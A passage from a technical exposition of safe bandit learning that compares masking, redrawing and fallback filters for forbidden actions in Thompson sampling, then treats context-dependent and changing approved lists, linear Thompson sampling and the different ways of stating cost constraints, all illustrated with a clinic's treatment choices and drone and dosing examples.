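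Russo and colleagues require that the admissible set depend on the unknown rates only through past observations. A committee that used private knowledge of the rates to draw up its list would violate this condition, because the list would then be evidence about the rates that the prior ignores. Results that average over a prior, such as the 14√(mT) bound, would no longer be guaranteed. Agrawal and Goyal's bounds would still hold however the committee chose the list, because they apply to every fixed set of true rates.

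Redrawing looks similar but is a different method. The learner draws rates for all K actions, and if a forbidden action has the highest draw, it discards all the draws and starts again until an approved action has the highest. This changes the choice among the approved actions. Suppose there is one untried forbidden action with a flat prior. If the highest approved draw is M, the forbidden draw falls below it with probability M. The learner therefore keeps a set of draws with probability equal to its highest approved draw, which favors sets with high draws.

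For example, suppose the clinic knows from long experience that treatment A's success rate is 0.50, while the other approved treatment, B, and one forbidden treatment are untried, so their draws are uniform between 0 and 1. With masking, B's draw is above 0.50 half the time, so B gets half the patients. With redrawing, the learner keeps a set of draws only if an approved treatment has the highest one. A wins if both other draws are below 0.50, which has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. B wins if its draw x is above 0.50 and the forbidden treatment's draw is below x, which has probability equal to the integral of x from 0.5 to 1, or 0.375. B's share is therefore 0.375/0.625 = 60%. With ten untried forbidden treatments, the chance that all their draws are below x is x¹⁰ instead of x, so B's share rises to 99.5%. The learner also needs about 11 attempts per patient, on average, to get a set it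 can keep.

The effect shrinks as data accumulates. Multiplying a Beta density by x is the same as updating it on one success, so each untried forbidden treatment acts like one extra recovery on the record of whichever approved treatment wins the draw. After hundreds of patients, a few extra recoveries make little difference.

Redrawing is the correct Bayesian method if the committee knows that the best of all K actions is on the list. Discarding every set of draws in which a forbidden action wins is the same as conditioning the prior on that fact, and the bound of 14√(mT) then holds on average over the conditioned prior. But if the committee removed actions because they were dangerous, it has no reason to believe that the best action is on the list. The results for flat Beta priors don't cover redrawing either.

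*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) defines masking a policy over a finite set of actions as setting the probability of each unsafe action to zero and rescaling the other probabilities to sum to 1. The name can cause confusion here, because for Thompson sampling this kind of masking is the same as redrawing. Applying the formula to the probabilities with which Thompson sampling picks each action gives the 60% and the 99.5% above.

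### Replacing a forbidden choice with a fallback

A third approach leaves the learner unchanged and adds a safety filter that replaces any forbidden action it picks with an approved fallback. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish between a fixed failsafe action and a random choice among the safe ones. A fixed fallback is easy to add to an existing system, but it can make the regret linear.

Suppose the clinic knows that its best approved treatment has a recovery rate of 0.50, and the fallback is the 0.30 treatment. If one forbidden treatment is untried and has a flat prior, Thompson sampling draws a rate above 0.50 for it half the time, so half the patients get the fallback. Their recovery rate is 0.20 lower than it would be with the best approved treatment. Over 10,000 patients, this means 1,000 fewer recoveries, in addition to the loss from excluding the forbidden treatment. With two untried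 forbidden treatments, as in the clinic with five treatments, at least one draw exceeds 0.50 three quarters of the time, and the loss is 1,500 recoveries. If the filter instead picked at random among the 0.30, 0.45 and 0.50 treatments, the loss with one forbidden treatment would still be about 420.

The loss stays linear because the algorithm gets no data on what happens when it picks the forbidden treatment. If the clinic records the fallback's results only under the fallback's name, the forbidden treatment's posterior stays flat, and the algorithm is as likely to pick that treatment for the last patient as for the first.

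The solution is to record each result under the action the learner chose. When the learner picks the forbidden treatment, the patient gets the fallback, and the clinic adds the outcome to the forbidden treatment's counts. The recovery rate estimated from those counts will be about 0.30, so the learner picks the treatment less and less often. Over 10,000 patients, the leading term gives about 112 such picks and 22 lost recoveries, instead of 5,000 picks and 1,000 lost recoveries. The forbidden treatment's posterior then correctly describes what happens when the learner picks it, though not the effect of the treatment itself.

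In *Compliance-Aware Bandits*, Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi (2016) study the same question for patients who don't take the treatment that an algorithm recommends. They show that standard regret bounds hold for any algorithm that credits the reward to the action it chose, because the algorithm then faces an ordinary bandit problem. Crediting the reward to the treatment the patient actually took can lead to linear regret.

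Their example of this has no forbidden action. A treatment lowers everyone's wellbeing by 0.25. Rich patients, who are already healthier, always take it, and poor patients take it only if a doctor prescribes it. If more than a quarter of the patients are rich, those who take the treatment look better off on average than those who don't. An algorithm that attributes outcomes to the treatment patients actually received therefore learns to prescribe it to poor patients, whom it harms. The same could happen in a clinic where doctors choose the fallback based on how ill each patient is.

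Information about the action actually taken is still useful. In simulations by Della Penna and colleagues with data from a large stroke trial, Thompson sampling that credited only the chosen treatment saved 7.9 more lives than random assignment. Two hybrid algorithms, which combine several ways of assigning credit and keep a regret guarantee, saved 8.9 and 9.2 more.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) describes the equivalent arrangement in reinforcement learning, where actions also affect later situations. If the filter is treated as part of the environment, the learning algorithm stays the same and keeps any guarantees it had. The drawback, called action aliasing in the paper, is that several unsafe actions lead to the same safe one and earn the same reward, so the learner can't tell them apart.

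With a list and a fixed fallback, every forbidden action has the same effect as the fallback, but Thompson sampling has to learn about each one separately. The learning regret therefore depends on K instead of m, with a worst case of order √(KT ln T). With 96 forbidden treatments, the leading term is about 2,150 lost recoveries over 10,000 patients. Giving everyone the fallback would lose only 2,000, so crediting the chosen action barely helps at this scale.

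A penalty speeds this up. If the clinic records a failure each time the learner picks a forbidden treatment, whatever happens to the patient, the probability that the treatment's draw exceeds 0.50 halves with every pick. The learner then makes only about log₂ T, or 13, such picks per forbidden treatment, losing 2.7 recoveries for each new one. Masking avoids this loss because the learner never picks a forbidden action. Krasowski and colleagues also found that a penalty for triggering the filter improved learning. In their experiments on balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions worked better on average than masking them. But the safe set in those problems changed from moment to moment, and their masking method for continuous actions could only use a box-shaped part of it, a limitation that doesn't apply to a fixed, finite list.

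### Errors in the list

With masking, the learner never plays an unapproved action, whatever the prior or the data. This guarantees safety only if every approved action is safe, which the algorithm does not check. The provably safe methods that Krasowski and colleagues survey depend on a similar condition. Their safety check may reject some safe actions, but it must never pass an unsafe one, which requires a model of the system that covers everything relevant to safety.

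A committee that relies on past patients can't meet this standard. Suppose it approves any treatment that 59 patients have taken without serious harm. A treatment that harms 5% of patients passes this test with probability 0.95⁵⁹, just under 5%, but one that harms 1% of patients passes with probability 0.99⁵⁹, or about 55%. Longer lists are also more likely to contain errors. If each approval has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the probability of at least one mistake is 3% for a list of 3 treatments and 39% for a list of 50.

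The harm from a wrong approval depends on how well the treatment works. Suppose the treatment that harms 1% of patients has a recovery rate of 0.30, and the best treatment on the list has a rate of 0.50. About 112 of 10,000 patients get the harmful treatment, and about one of them is harmed. If its recovery rate is instead 0.70, Thompson sampling gives it to about 9,800 patients, and about 98 are harmed. The algorithm receives data only on recoveries, so nothing in that data would lead it to stop giving the treatment.

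A wrong refusal is harder to notice because the clinic gets no data on the treatment it refused. If the committee refuses a harmless treatment with a recovery rate of 0.70, the 2,000 lost recoveries never appear in the clinic's records, and every approved treatment may appear to perform as expected. Only evidence from elsewhere or a trial of the refused treatment can reveal the mistake.

The clinic can catch some wrong approvals by recording harms separately from recoveries. Some algorithms use such a signal to learn which actions are safe. *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) presents such algorithms, which play unsafe actions only about ln T times in total. The committee can also monitor the harms itself and remove a treatment when they become too frequent, though the list is then no longer fixed.

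## Approved lists that depend on the context or change over time

A treatment may be dangerous for some patients and safe for others, so a single list for everyone excludes more than it needs to. In the clinic with two age groups, A is the better treatment for the young and B for the old. Suppose A is also dangerous for old patients. If the committee can issue only one list, it has to forbid A, and each young patient's chance of recovery falls from 80% to 40%. With equal numbers of young and old, that is 20 lost recoveries per 100 patients. The committee avoids this loss if it can approve A for the young alone.

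Write S(x) for the actions the committee approves in context x. In round t the learner sees the context x_t and picks an action a_t from S(x_t). The benchmark is the best approved action for each case, so the learning regret is

R_S(T) = Σ [max μ(x_t, a) − μ(x_t, a_t)],

where the sum runs over the rounds and the maximum over the actions in S(x_t). The exclusion cost likewise becomes a separate number for each context. One of the benchmarks that Sarkar and Sinha (2026) use for problems with unknown costs, in *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts*, has the same form: a policy that in every context plays only actions whose cost is within the limit.

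### A separate table for each context

With few contexts, the clinic can keep a separate table of Beta counts for each one and run Thompson sampling on that context's approved actions. Suppose context x occurs T_x times and has m_x approved actions. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the worst-case learning regret in that context is √(m_x T_x), and the total is the sum of these terms. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

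Σ √(m_x T_x) ≤ √(Σ m_x · Σ T_x) = √(MT),

where M is the total number of approved context–action pairs. The clinic doesn't need to know how often each context will occur, as long as past outcomes do not influence who arrives next.

With 10 contexts, 20 actions, 4 approved actions per context and 10,000 rounds, M is 40 and the bound is √400,000, or about 632. Without the lists, there would be 200 context-action pairs and the bound would be about 1,414. Both figures assume the least favorable mix of patients, which here is equal numbers in every context. If all 10,000 patients had the same context, the bound with the list would be 200.

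Keeping a separate table for each context stops working when the context is detailed. Ten yes/no facts about a patient make 1,024 contexts, and with 4 approved actions in each, the regret bound is 6,400 out of a possible 10,000. Thirty such facts make about a billion contexts, so nearly every patient has a context that hasn't appeared before.

### Linear Thompson sampling

A linear model shares information between contexts. For each patient, every available action has a feature vector b, a list of d numbers that describes the treatment and the patient together. The model assumes that the mean reward is b·θ, the sum of the features, each multiplied by its own unknown weight in θ. Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs*, proved the first substantial regret bounds for Thompson sampling in this setting. Their algorithm needs a noise level R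 and a matrix B that starts as the identity matrix. Each round has four steps.

1. Compute the least-squares estimate θ̂ = B⁻¹ Σ b·r, where the sum runs over past rounds, b is the feature vector of the action played and r is its reward.
2. Draw random weights θ̃ from a normal distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance v²B⁻¹, where v = R√(9d ln(T/δ)) and δ is the probability with which the regret guarantee may fail.
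3. Play the available action with the highest b·θ̃.
4. Observe the reward and add the matrix bbᵀ to B.

Suppose the features are the doses of two drugs. A full dose of X is (1, 0), a full dose of Y is (0, 1), and half of each is (0.5, 0.5). Nine patients have taken X and six recovered. The estimated weights are 0.6 and 0. The first is 6/10 rather than 6/9 because the identity matrix acts like one extra patient per drug with no recovery. The mixture has an estimated recovery rate of 0.3, although nobody has tried it. The uncertainty of an action is s = √(bᵀB⁻¹b), which is 0.32 for X, 0.52 for the mixture and 1 for Y. If one patient now takes the mixture, the uncertainty about Y falls to 0.90, even though nobody has taken Y alone.

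Agrawal and Goyal prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order d^1.5 √T or d√(T ln K), whichever is smaller, up to logarithmic factors in T and 1/δ. Here K is the number of actions available in a round, and regret is measured against the best of them. The first bound also holds for infinitely many actions.

In a linear model, shortening the list helps much less than it does with separate tables, because the learner has d weights to estimate however many actions are available. In the proof, the number of actions K enters through a factor √ln(tK) in round t. At t = 10,000, cutting the list from 20 actions to 4 lowers this factor by about 7%, whereas it lowered the bound for separate tables by 55%.

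### Why a filter leaves the bound intact

Agrawal and Goyal let an adversary choose the feature vectors in each round, after seeing all earlier actions and rewards but before the learner draws θ̃, so any filter that removes actions before the draw is a special case. The committee may base its list on the patient, past results or private knowledge of θ, and the regret bound still holds against the best approved action. If the list has fewer than K actions, one can fill the empty places with copies of an approved action without changing the benchmark or the choice.

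The proof bounds the regret in each round separately, using that round's approved list. Unless the data are very unrepresentative, the draw for the best approved action exceeds its true mean with probability at least 1/(4e√π), about 1 in 19. When that happens, an action whose gap is large compared with its uncertainty is almost never chosen. So in at least roughly one round in 19, the learner plays an action whose gap is at most a fixed multiple of its uncertainty. From this, Agrawal and Goyal show that the expected regret in any round is at most a multiple of the expected uncertainty of the action played. These uncertainties add up to at most 5√(dT ln T), because playing an action reduces the uncertainty about it and about similar actions.

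The argument no longer holds if the filter reacts to the draw. If a reviewer removes whichever of two treatments has the higher draw, the patient always gets the other one. After enough data, that is nearly always the worse treatment, so the regret against the better one grows in proportion to T. Lists that the algorithm learns are also harder to handle. *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (Moradipari, Amani and colleagues, 2019) points out that the best safe action may be missing from the current list. The allowed region may also depend on the random draw, as in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025).

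### Does Thompson sampling need a wider posterior?

For linear problems with many actions, upper confidence bound algorithms have regret of order d√T up to logarithms, and no algorithm can do better in general. The d^1.5 √T bound for Thompson sampling is larger by a factor of √d, and this extra factor comes from v. If the noise is normal with standard deviation R, the ordinary Bayesian posterior has v = R. Agrawal and Goyal multiply this v by √(9d ln(T/δ)), which is about 33 for d = 10, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

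Hamidi and Bayati (2020) show in *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* what can go wrong without the widening. In their simplest example, the algorithm has observed each of d features once, and an adversary who knows θ then offers two actions. One is to do nothing, with reward 0. The other, A, points along the error in the current estimate, so its true mean reward is about +√d/2 but its estimated reward is about −√d/2. With 100 features these are +5 and −5, and the ordinary draw for A has mean −5 and standard deviation 1.1, so the algorithm picks A with probability about 1 in 260,000 per round. Doing nothing brings no new information, so the adversary can keep offering the same two actions, and this probability stays the same until the algorithm picks A. If the draws were √d = 10 times wider, the algorithm would pick A with probability about a third from the start.

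A safety committee's list is unlikely to match the algorithm's errors by accident. Hamidi and Bayati consider competing platforms, where one uses its extra data to interfere with the other's choices. But they also construct a failure with no adversary and a fixed list of three actions: do nothing, A′ and A. A′ contains d harmful features, and A contains those plus 2d helpful ones, so A is good overall. With probability 1/4 the algorithm tries A′ first and gets a bad result. Since A contains everything in A′, the estimate for A falls by the same amount, and the algorithm switches to doing nothing. If each weight is about 1, the chance of trying A in a given later round is typically about 1 in 1,300 when d = 100, and below one in a billion when d = 400. A clinic would make the same mistake if it tested a drug's toxic ingredient alone and then rejected the whole drug.

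These failures occur only when the algorithm's assumptions are wrong. In the three-action example, its prior is centred on weights of 0 when the true weights are around 1. In another example, the only error is that the data are less noisy than the algorithm assumes. If the prior and noise level are correct and the lists don't depend on hidden knowledge of θ, the prior-averaged regret is of order d√T without widening.

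Widening the posterior can increase regret. Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling*, describe widening as counting each observation as only a fraction α of one. With α proportional to 1/d, they recover the d^1.5 √T bound, up to a logarithm. They also prove that regret can be of that order with this choice of α, so a better proof can't remove the extra √d from the widened algorithm.

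In *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)*, Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke (2025) prove that Thompson sampling without widening has regret of order d√T ln T when the learner chooses from one fixed set that surrounds the origin and has a smooth, evenly curved boundary, such as a ball. On a disk with a true weight vector of length 1, a draw that points 0.1 radians off the true direction gives an action that is also 0.1 radians off. That action loses about 0.005 in reward and adds about 0.01 to the information in the direction perpendicular to the true weight vector. So even a draw that underestimates the best action's reward gives the algorithm information in proportion to the reward lost.

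This link fails at corners of the action set. *Geometry Meets Incentives (2025)*, a paper on persuading people to explore, notes that if the best action under current beliefs is a corner, a little new information does not change the choice. Abeille and colleagues describe the actions in the known counterexamples as traps that incur regret but yield no information.

### Does an approved set keep the right shape?

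An approved list usually doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. A list of four treatments is four separate points, so it does not surround the origin and has no curved boundary. Even when the actions form a ball, a linear safety limit cuts off part of it, leaving a flat face that violates the curvature condition and a sharp edge that violates smoothness. Lists that vary with the patient also fall outside the theorem, because it assumes a single fixed set.

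Some restricted sets still meet the conditions for the regret bound. A smaller ball or an ellipsoid centred on the origin does, since Abeille and colleagues show that the conditions still hold when a set is stretched or squeezed. Rounded cubes do too, but the leading term of the bound grows as the corners get sharper. For the set where the absolute values of the coordinates, each raised to the eleventh power, add up to at most a fixed limit, that term is 10 times larger than for a ball.

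Thompson sampling may still do well without widening on a set that fails the conditions. For example, the ordinary bandit with K unrelated actions is a linear problem in which each action has its own feature. Its action set is a finite list, but Thompson sampling without widening is close to optimal. Abeille and colleagues leave open exactly which sets allow the best rate. Hamidi and Bayati propose a method that widens the posterior only slightly when the uncertainty is similar in all directions and the best action varies a lot from round to round. In their simulation with 50 features and 100 random actions per round, its regret was much closer to that of the unwidened version than to that of the fully widened one. With a strict approved list, the best action may vary little from round to round, because the same action may be best for nearly everyone.

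For a short list, keeping the widening is the sensible default, since Hamidi and Bayati's counterexamples need only two or three actions. The bound is then d√(T ln K), and *A General Theory of the Stochastic Linear Bandit and Its Applications (2020)* also covers lists that change every round, provided they never exceed a fixed length. More complicated algorithms reach √(dT ln K), which is smaller by a factor of √d. An upper confidence bound algorithm is another option. Its main drawback is that finding the most optimistic action can be computationally intractable on large or continuous sets, but a short list needs only one calculation per action.

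### Actions that come and go

A treatment can also be unavailable for reasons unrelated to the patient, such as a supply shortage or a safety review. Researchers call a bandit problem in which the available actions change between rounds a sleeping bandit problem. Kleinberg, Niculescu-Mizil and Sharma (2010), in *Regret bounds for sleeping experts and bandits*, let an adversary decide which actions are available in each round, while every action keeps a fixed mean reward. Because the best single action may be unavailable, they compare the learner with the best ordering of the actions, which ranks them by mean reward and always plays the highest-ranked one available.

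Their algorithm plays an action the first time it appears, and otherwise the available action with the highest upper confidence bound. If the actions are in order from best to worst, its regret is at most

(66 ln T + O(1)) · Σ 1/(μ_i − μ_{i+1}),

where the sum runs over neighbouring pairs. They also prove that, up to a constant factor, every algorithm that learns reasonably fast must have this much regret on some sequence of available sets.

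With sleeping actions, the gaps between neighbours in the ranking matter, and not only the gaps to the best action as in an ordinary bandit problem, because a shortage may leave the clinic with any two of its treatments. For the clinic's five rates of 0.30, 0.45, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, the inverse gaps to the best action add up to 21.5, and those between neighbours add up to 46.7. Most of the increase comes from the 0.45 and 0.50 treatments, which the clinic has to tell apart if the better ones run out.

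At T = 10,000 this bound is about 28,000, more than the number of patients, so it is useful only for showing how regret grows. Kleinberg and colleagues also give a version of the bound that allows small gaps, and choosing its free parameter well gives a worst-case regret of order √(KT ln T). This is the same rate as when every action is always available, with K counting every action that ever appears.

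Thompson sampling can handle this setting with a mask that changes from round to round. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Stochastic Sleeping Bandits* (Chatterjee, Ghalme and colleagues, 2017) measures the method's regret against the best available action in each round, for sets that vary arbitrarily. It shows that the regret is of order ln T, which matches the best known lower bound up to constants. If the committee suspends a treatment and later reinstates it, the clinic can keep using the old counts, provided the recovery rate has not changed.

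### Approving a new action midway

When the committee approves another treatment, the benchmark changes from that round on. Suppose the clinic starts with treatments that have recovery rates of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.50, and the committee approves the 0.70 treatment after 5,000 of the 10,000 patients. Excluding that treatment loses an average of 0.20 recoveries per patient until then, or 1,000 in total, and none afterwards.

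Almost all the regret comes from the delay in approving the new treatment, and switching to it afterwards adds little. The clinic already knows the old treatments' recovery rates well, so it uses them only while the new one has had bad luck. By the argument in Agrawal and Goyal's proof for Beta priors, this affects about a dozen further patients on average, with two or three lost recoveries.

If the new treatment has a rate of 0.30 instead, the clinic loses about 21 recoveries over the remaining 5,000 patients, nearly as many as if the committee had approved it at the start. If the committee approves a new treatment every month, the clinic loses a similar number of recoveries for each poor one. The loss can be smaller in a linear model, because data on similar treatments already give an estimate for the new one.

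Kleinberg and colleagues' rule of playing every new action on its first appearance would be too risky for a treatment whose safety is still in question, and Thompson sampling does not need it. But Thompson sampling with a flat prior would still give the treatment to about half of the first patients after approval. The committee could limit the treatment's share for the first few hundred patients. If its recovery rate is actually 0.70, each patient who gets the 0.50 treatment because of the limit has a 0.20 lower chance of recovery.

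### Deployed examples

Commercial use of Thompson sampling came before the theory for linear models. Agrawal and Goyal mention an industrial-scale system that used it to predict clicks on search advertisements in Microsoft's Bing search engine.

Yahoo's front page was an early case of an approved list that changes over time. Human editors chose a pool of about 20 news articles, adding new ones and removing old ones, and the software decided which one to show each visitor. In 2010 Lihong Li and colleagues tested a linear upper confidence bound algorithm by replaying more than 33 million logged visits. It got 12.5% more clicks than a bandit algorithm that ignored the context. Agrawal and Goyal note that Thompson sampling matched or beat upper confidence bound methods in later experiments by Chapelle and Li on advertising and news recommendation, and that it handled delayed feedback better.

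HeartSteps, a mobile app that encourages people to walk more, uses Thompson sampling with a linear model. Several times a day it decides whether to send an activity suggestion, based on the user's situation, and the reward depends on the number of steps in the next half hour. If the phone detects that the user is driving, the only approved action is to send nothing. In a first six-week trial, which randomized suggestions with fixed probabilities instead of using a learning algorithm, a suggestion raised the step count in that half hour by about 14% on average. The effect faded during the trial, which is a problem for any method that assumes fixed mean rewards.

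The designers also keep the probability of sending a suggestion away from 0 and 1, so they can still estimate its effect after the study. With this limit, regret against a policy that always takes the better option grows linearly. Suppose each of two options must have a probability of at least 0.1, and their mean rewards differ by 0.1. Even a policy that gives the better option the maximum probability of 0.9 from the start loses 0.01 per round, or 100 over 10,000 rounds. Like the loss from excluding options, this loss is the same for every learning algorithm, and the learning regret is measured against the best policy that respects the limits.

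## What a safety constraint can require

An approved list settles in advance which actions are safe. People can instead tell the learner how much harm is acceptable and let it measure the harm itself, which requires a second signal. Each time the clinic treats a patient, it records a reward, such as recovery, and a cost, such as a serious side effect. Every action has an unknown mean reward μ and an unknown mean cost c, and the clinic sets a threshold τ for the cost. The cost need not be an injury. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) gives the example of an app that sends notifications to keep people engaged, where the cost reflects the chance that they tire of the notifications and opt out.

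The constraint "keep the cost below τ" is ambiguous. The limit can apply to each round or to the running total, to each action or to the average over a random mixture of actions, and to the mean cost or the cost that actually occurs. It can forbid violations entirely or allow a few. These choices affect both how much harm the learner may do and the benchmark for its regret.

### One harmful action under different rules

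Chen and colleagues' 2022 paper on safe bandits uses an example with two actions. The mild action has mean reward 1/2 and cost 0, and the harmful one has mean reward 1 and cost 1. Suppose τ = 0.1 and T = 10,000.

A limit on the running total allows a total cost of τT = 1,000. The best policy reaches this limit by playing the harmful action 1,000 times and the mild one 9,000 times, for a reward of 1,000 + 4,500 = 5,500. The order doesn't matter, so the harmful plays could all come at the start.

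Under a mixture rule, the learner picks a probability for each action in every round, and the average cost under those probabilities must be at most τ. The best mixture plays the harmful action with probability 0.1 and earns 0.55 per round. Over 10,000 rounds, this again gives about 1,000 harmful plays and a reward of 5,500, but the harm is spread evenly across them.

A limit on each single action forbids the harmful action in every round, and the best the learner can do is 5,000.

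| Rule | Benchmark for regret | Harmful plays | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost at most τT | Best policy within the budget | 1,000 | 5,500 |
| Average cost of each round's mixture at most τ | Best mixture within the limit | about 1,000 | 5,500 |
| Mean cost of each action played at most τ | Best action within the limit | 0 | 5,000 |

A learner that always plays the mild action has no regret against the best safe action, but it loses 0.05 per round to the best mixture, or 500 in total. Genalti, Stradi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* that the benchmark under the second rule has to be a mixture because the best strategy plays a high-reward action that breaks the limit as often as the limit allows. In this example the best mixture earns 1 + τ times as much as the mild action, so the ratio approaches two as τ approaches 1. *Adversarial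 Bandits with Knapsacks* (2018) mentions the same factor of two for simple problems with a total budget. Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2013), who introduced such problems in *Bandits with Knapsacks*, consider this gap the reason these problems are harder than ordinary bandits.

Genalti and colleagues require their hard constraints to hold in every round with high probability, but they apply these constraints to the mixture's average cost, a practice they describe as standard. An algorithm may therefore meet a hard constraint and still give the harmful treatment to about 1,000 patients.

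The mixture rule has some merit. Before the draw, every patient faces a 10% chance of harm, the same as from a single treatment that harms one patient in ten, which the per-action rule permits. But if the draw selects the harmful treatment, the clinic knows that it will harm the patient and that a harmless treatment is available. Chen and colleagues reject both budgets and mixtures for clinical trials because both expose a fixed share of patients to the unsafe treatment.

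Their simulations also show that algorithms designed for these rules do badly on the per-action rule even when mixing actions has no benefit. In a problem with four actions where the best mixture is a single safe action, two such algorithms played an unsafe action at least 8,000 times in 50,000 rounds. An algorithm designed for single actions did so about 550 times. The first two algorithms have more to explore because there are far more mixtures than actions.

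### How violations cancel

A constraint on the sum of costs over rounds lets rounds below the limit offset rounds above it. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) describes a mean cost that alternates between ε above the limit and ε below it. The differences from the limit never add up to more than ε, yet half the rounds exceed the limit. With a limit of τ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and 10,000 rounds, 5,000 rounds have a mean cost of 0.15 and the differences sum to zero.

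The remedy is to add up only the excesses. Write [z]⁺ for the larger of z and 0. The positive-part violation is

V(T) = Σ [c(a_t) − τ]⁺,

where a_t is the action in round t. A round above the limit increases V, and a round below it leaves V unchanged. In the alternating example V is εT/2, or 250.

Cancellation also occurs in practice. Many algorithms penalize the constrained quantity with a weight that they raise after a violation and lower when there is slack. Pandit and colleagues tested two such algorithms on a simulated drone, where the learner picks one of six controllers for each flight and the average overshoot must stay within 1.75 cm. Because the weight starts at zero, both algorithms began by breaking the limit. They took about 10,000 flights to settle, and more than half of their total violation occurred in that phase. An algorithm that instead recalculates the weight in every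 round from its current estimates of the constrained quantity settled within 1,000 flights. In this task and one on heating a building, its positive-part violation was six to nine times lower. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) makes a related point about reinforcement learning. If a guarantee permits cancellation, only the final mixture of all the policies tried is safe, and the learning process may not be.

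The positive part removes only the averaging done outside it. In the two-action example, the best mixture has an average cost of exactly 0.1 in every round, so V is zero if the formula uses the mixture's average. If it uses the cost of the action actually played, V is about 1,000 × 0.9 = 900. Pandit and colleagues use the mixture's average, and their main result also averages over contexts. A treatment with a mean cost of 0.15 for old patients and 0.05 for young ones would therefore meet the limit if the two groups were equally large, although it exceeds the limit for every old patient. Pandit and colleagues also prove a version that applies the limit in each context, which requires some mixture to be safely below the limit in every context.

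Regret can cancel across rounds too. Suppose the learner also has a placebo with no reward and no cost, and alternates between it and the harmful action. Its average reward is 1/2, the same as the mild action's, so its regret against the best safe action is zero. Gangrade and Saligrama therefore count only the positive part of each round's regret as well, which gives 5,000 × 0.5 = 2,500. Chen and colleagues use a single measure that adds the larger of the lost reward and the excess cost in each round. Each placebo round adds 0.5 and each harmful round adds 0.9, for a total of 7,000.

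### No violations or a few

Hard enforcement requires V(T) to be zero with high probability, while soft enforcement requires only that V(T) grow more slowly than T. Both can use the same benchmark. Pacchiano and colleagues note that a learner that must respect the limit from the first round has to know at least one safe action. The regret of such methods grows as that action's safety margin shrinks. Soft enforcement can work without knowing a safe action in advance.

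V(T) can be small even when there are many violations. A V(T) of 90 could come from 100 plays that exceed the limit by 0.9 or from 10,000 that exceed it by 0.009. The second case is realistic. Chen and colleagues use data from an arthritis drug trial in which 18.4% of patients on 75 mg and 20.9% of those on 150 mg had infections, and the two doses worked about equally well. With a threshold of 20%, the 150 mg dose is slightly unsafe. They estimate that their algorithms would need about 100,000 patients to give the larger dose to fewer than a third of them, so they prefer to weight violations by size.

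Sometimes even soft enforcement is impossible. Genalti and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Mannor and others that no algorithm can guarantee that regret and total violation both grow more slowly than T if an adversary sets both the rewards and the costs. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) bounds the positive-part violation when costs come from a fixed distribution. When an adversary sets the costs, it bounds only the sum in which negative terms can cancel positive ones, and a weaker form of regret.

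### Mean cost and actual cost

A limit on the mean cost still averages over the possible outcomes for one patient. This makes little difference if the cost is binary, because the mean cost is then the probability of harm, and keeping the actual cost below τ with probability at least 1 − δ just means keeping the probability of harm at or below δ. For costs that come in degrees, such as toxicity or temperature, the mean can be below τ while the actual cost still has a substantial chance of exceeding it.

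Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, study a learner that chooses a dose between 0 and 1 for each patient. A known increasing function g turns the dose into a strength, with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. The actual cost is

C = g(dose) · (c(x) + noise),

where c(x) is the mean cost of a full dose for a patient with context x. The reward has the same form. A higher dose therefore increases the noise along with the mean.

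Suppose the full dose has a mean cost of 0.4, the noise is normal with standard deviation 0.5, and the limit is 0.5. The full dose satisfies a constraint on the mean cost, but the actual cost exceeds the limit for 42% of patients who receive it. If the mean and standard deviation both scale with the dose, this falls to 12% at half strength and 0.07% at quarter strength.

Dragazis and Pacchiano prove that the actual cost stays within τ with probability at least 1 − δ if the dose satisfies

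g(dose) · (c(x) + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ,

where κ measures the size of the noise and equals the standard deviation if the noise is normal. With δ = 0.05, the strength in the example can be at most 0.5/1.62, or 0.31. The condition is cautious because it has to hold for every noise distribution of that size. With normal noise the cost exceeds the limit only 0.7% of the time at this strength, and a strength of 0.41 would have met the 5% target.

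The 5% applies to each patient separately, so among 10,000 patients as many as 500 could exceed the limit. For a 95% chance that none of them does, the clinic could set δ to 0.05/10,000, which lowers the strength to 0.17.

Regret is measured against the best dose for each patient that satisfies the same condition, chosen with full knowledge of the mean rewards and costs. This is the largest permitted dose if the treatment helps the patient, and zero otherwise. The algorithm uses an optimistic estimate of the reward and a pessimistic estimate of the cost. For linear models with d features, its regret bound is of order d√T up to logarithms. If the feature and weight vectors have length at most 1, the bound includes a factor of 1 + 1/τ, so a threshold of 0.1 multiplies it by 11. The bound does not depend on δ, because a stricter δ lowers the benchmark's doses as well as the learner's. It does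 add to the exclusion cost, as a shorter approved list does. Dragazis and Pacchiano leave Bayesian methods, which would include Thompson sampling, for future work.

In their experiments, the actual cost exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds at all ten thresholds they tried. For an algorithm that limits only the mean cost, the figure was 24% at the strictest threshold, 0.1, and 13% at the loosest, 1.0. Much of this difference arises because an algorithm that limits only the mean tends to choose doses whose mean cost is close to the limit, where the actual cost exceeds it about half the time. They also used NASA data on ageing lithium-ion batteries, with current as the dose, voltage change as the reward and temperature as the cost. However, they fitted a linear model to about 100,000 records and treated it as the truth, so this experiment can't show what happens when real temperatures depart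 from the model.

### Which rule fits which case

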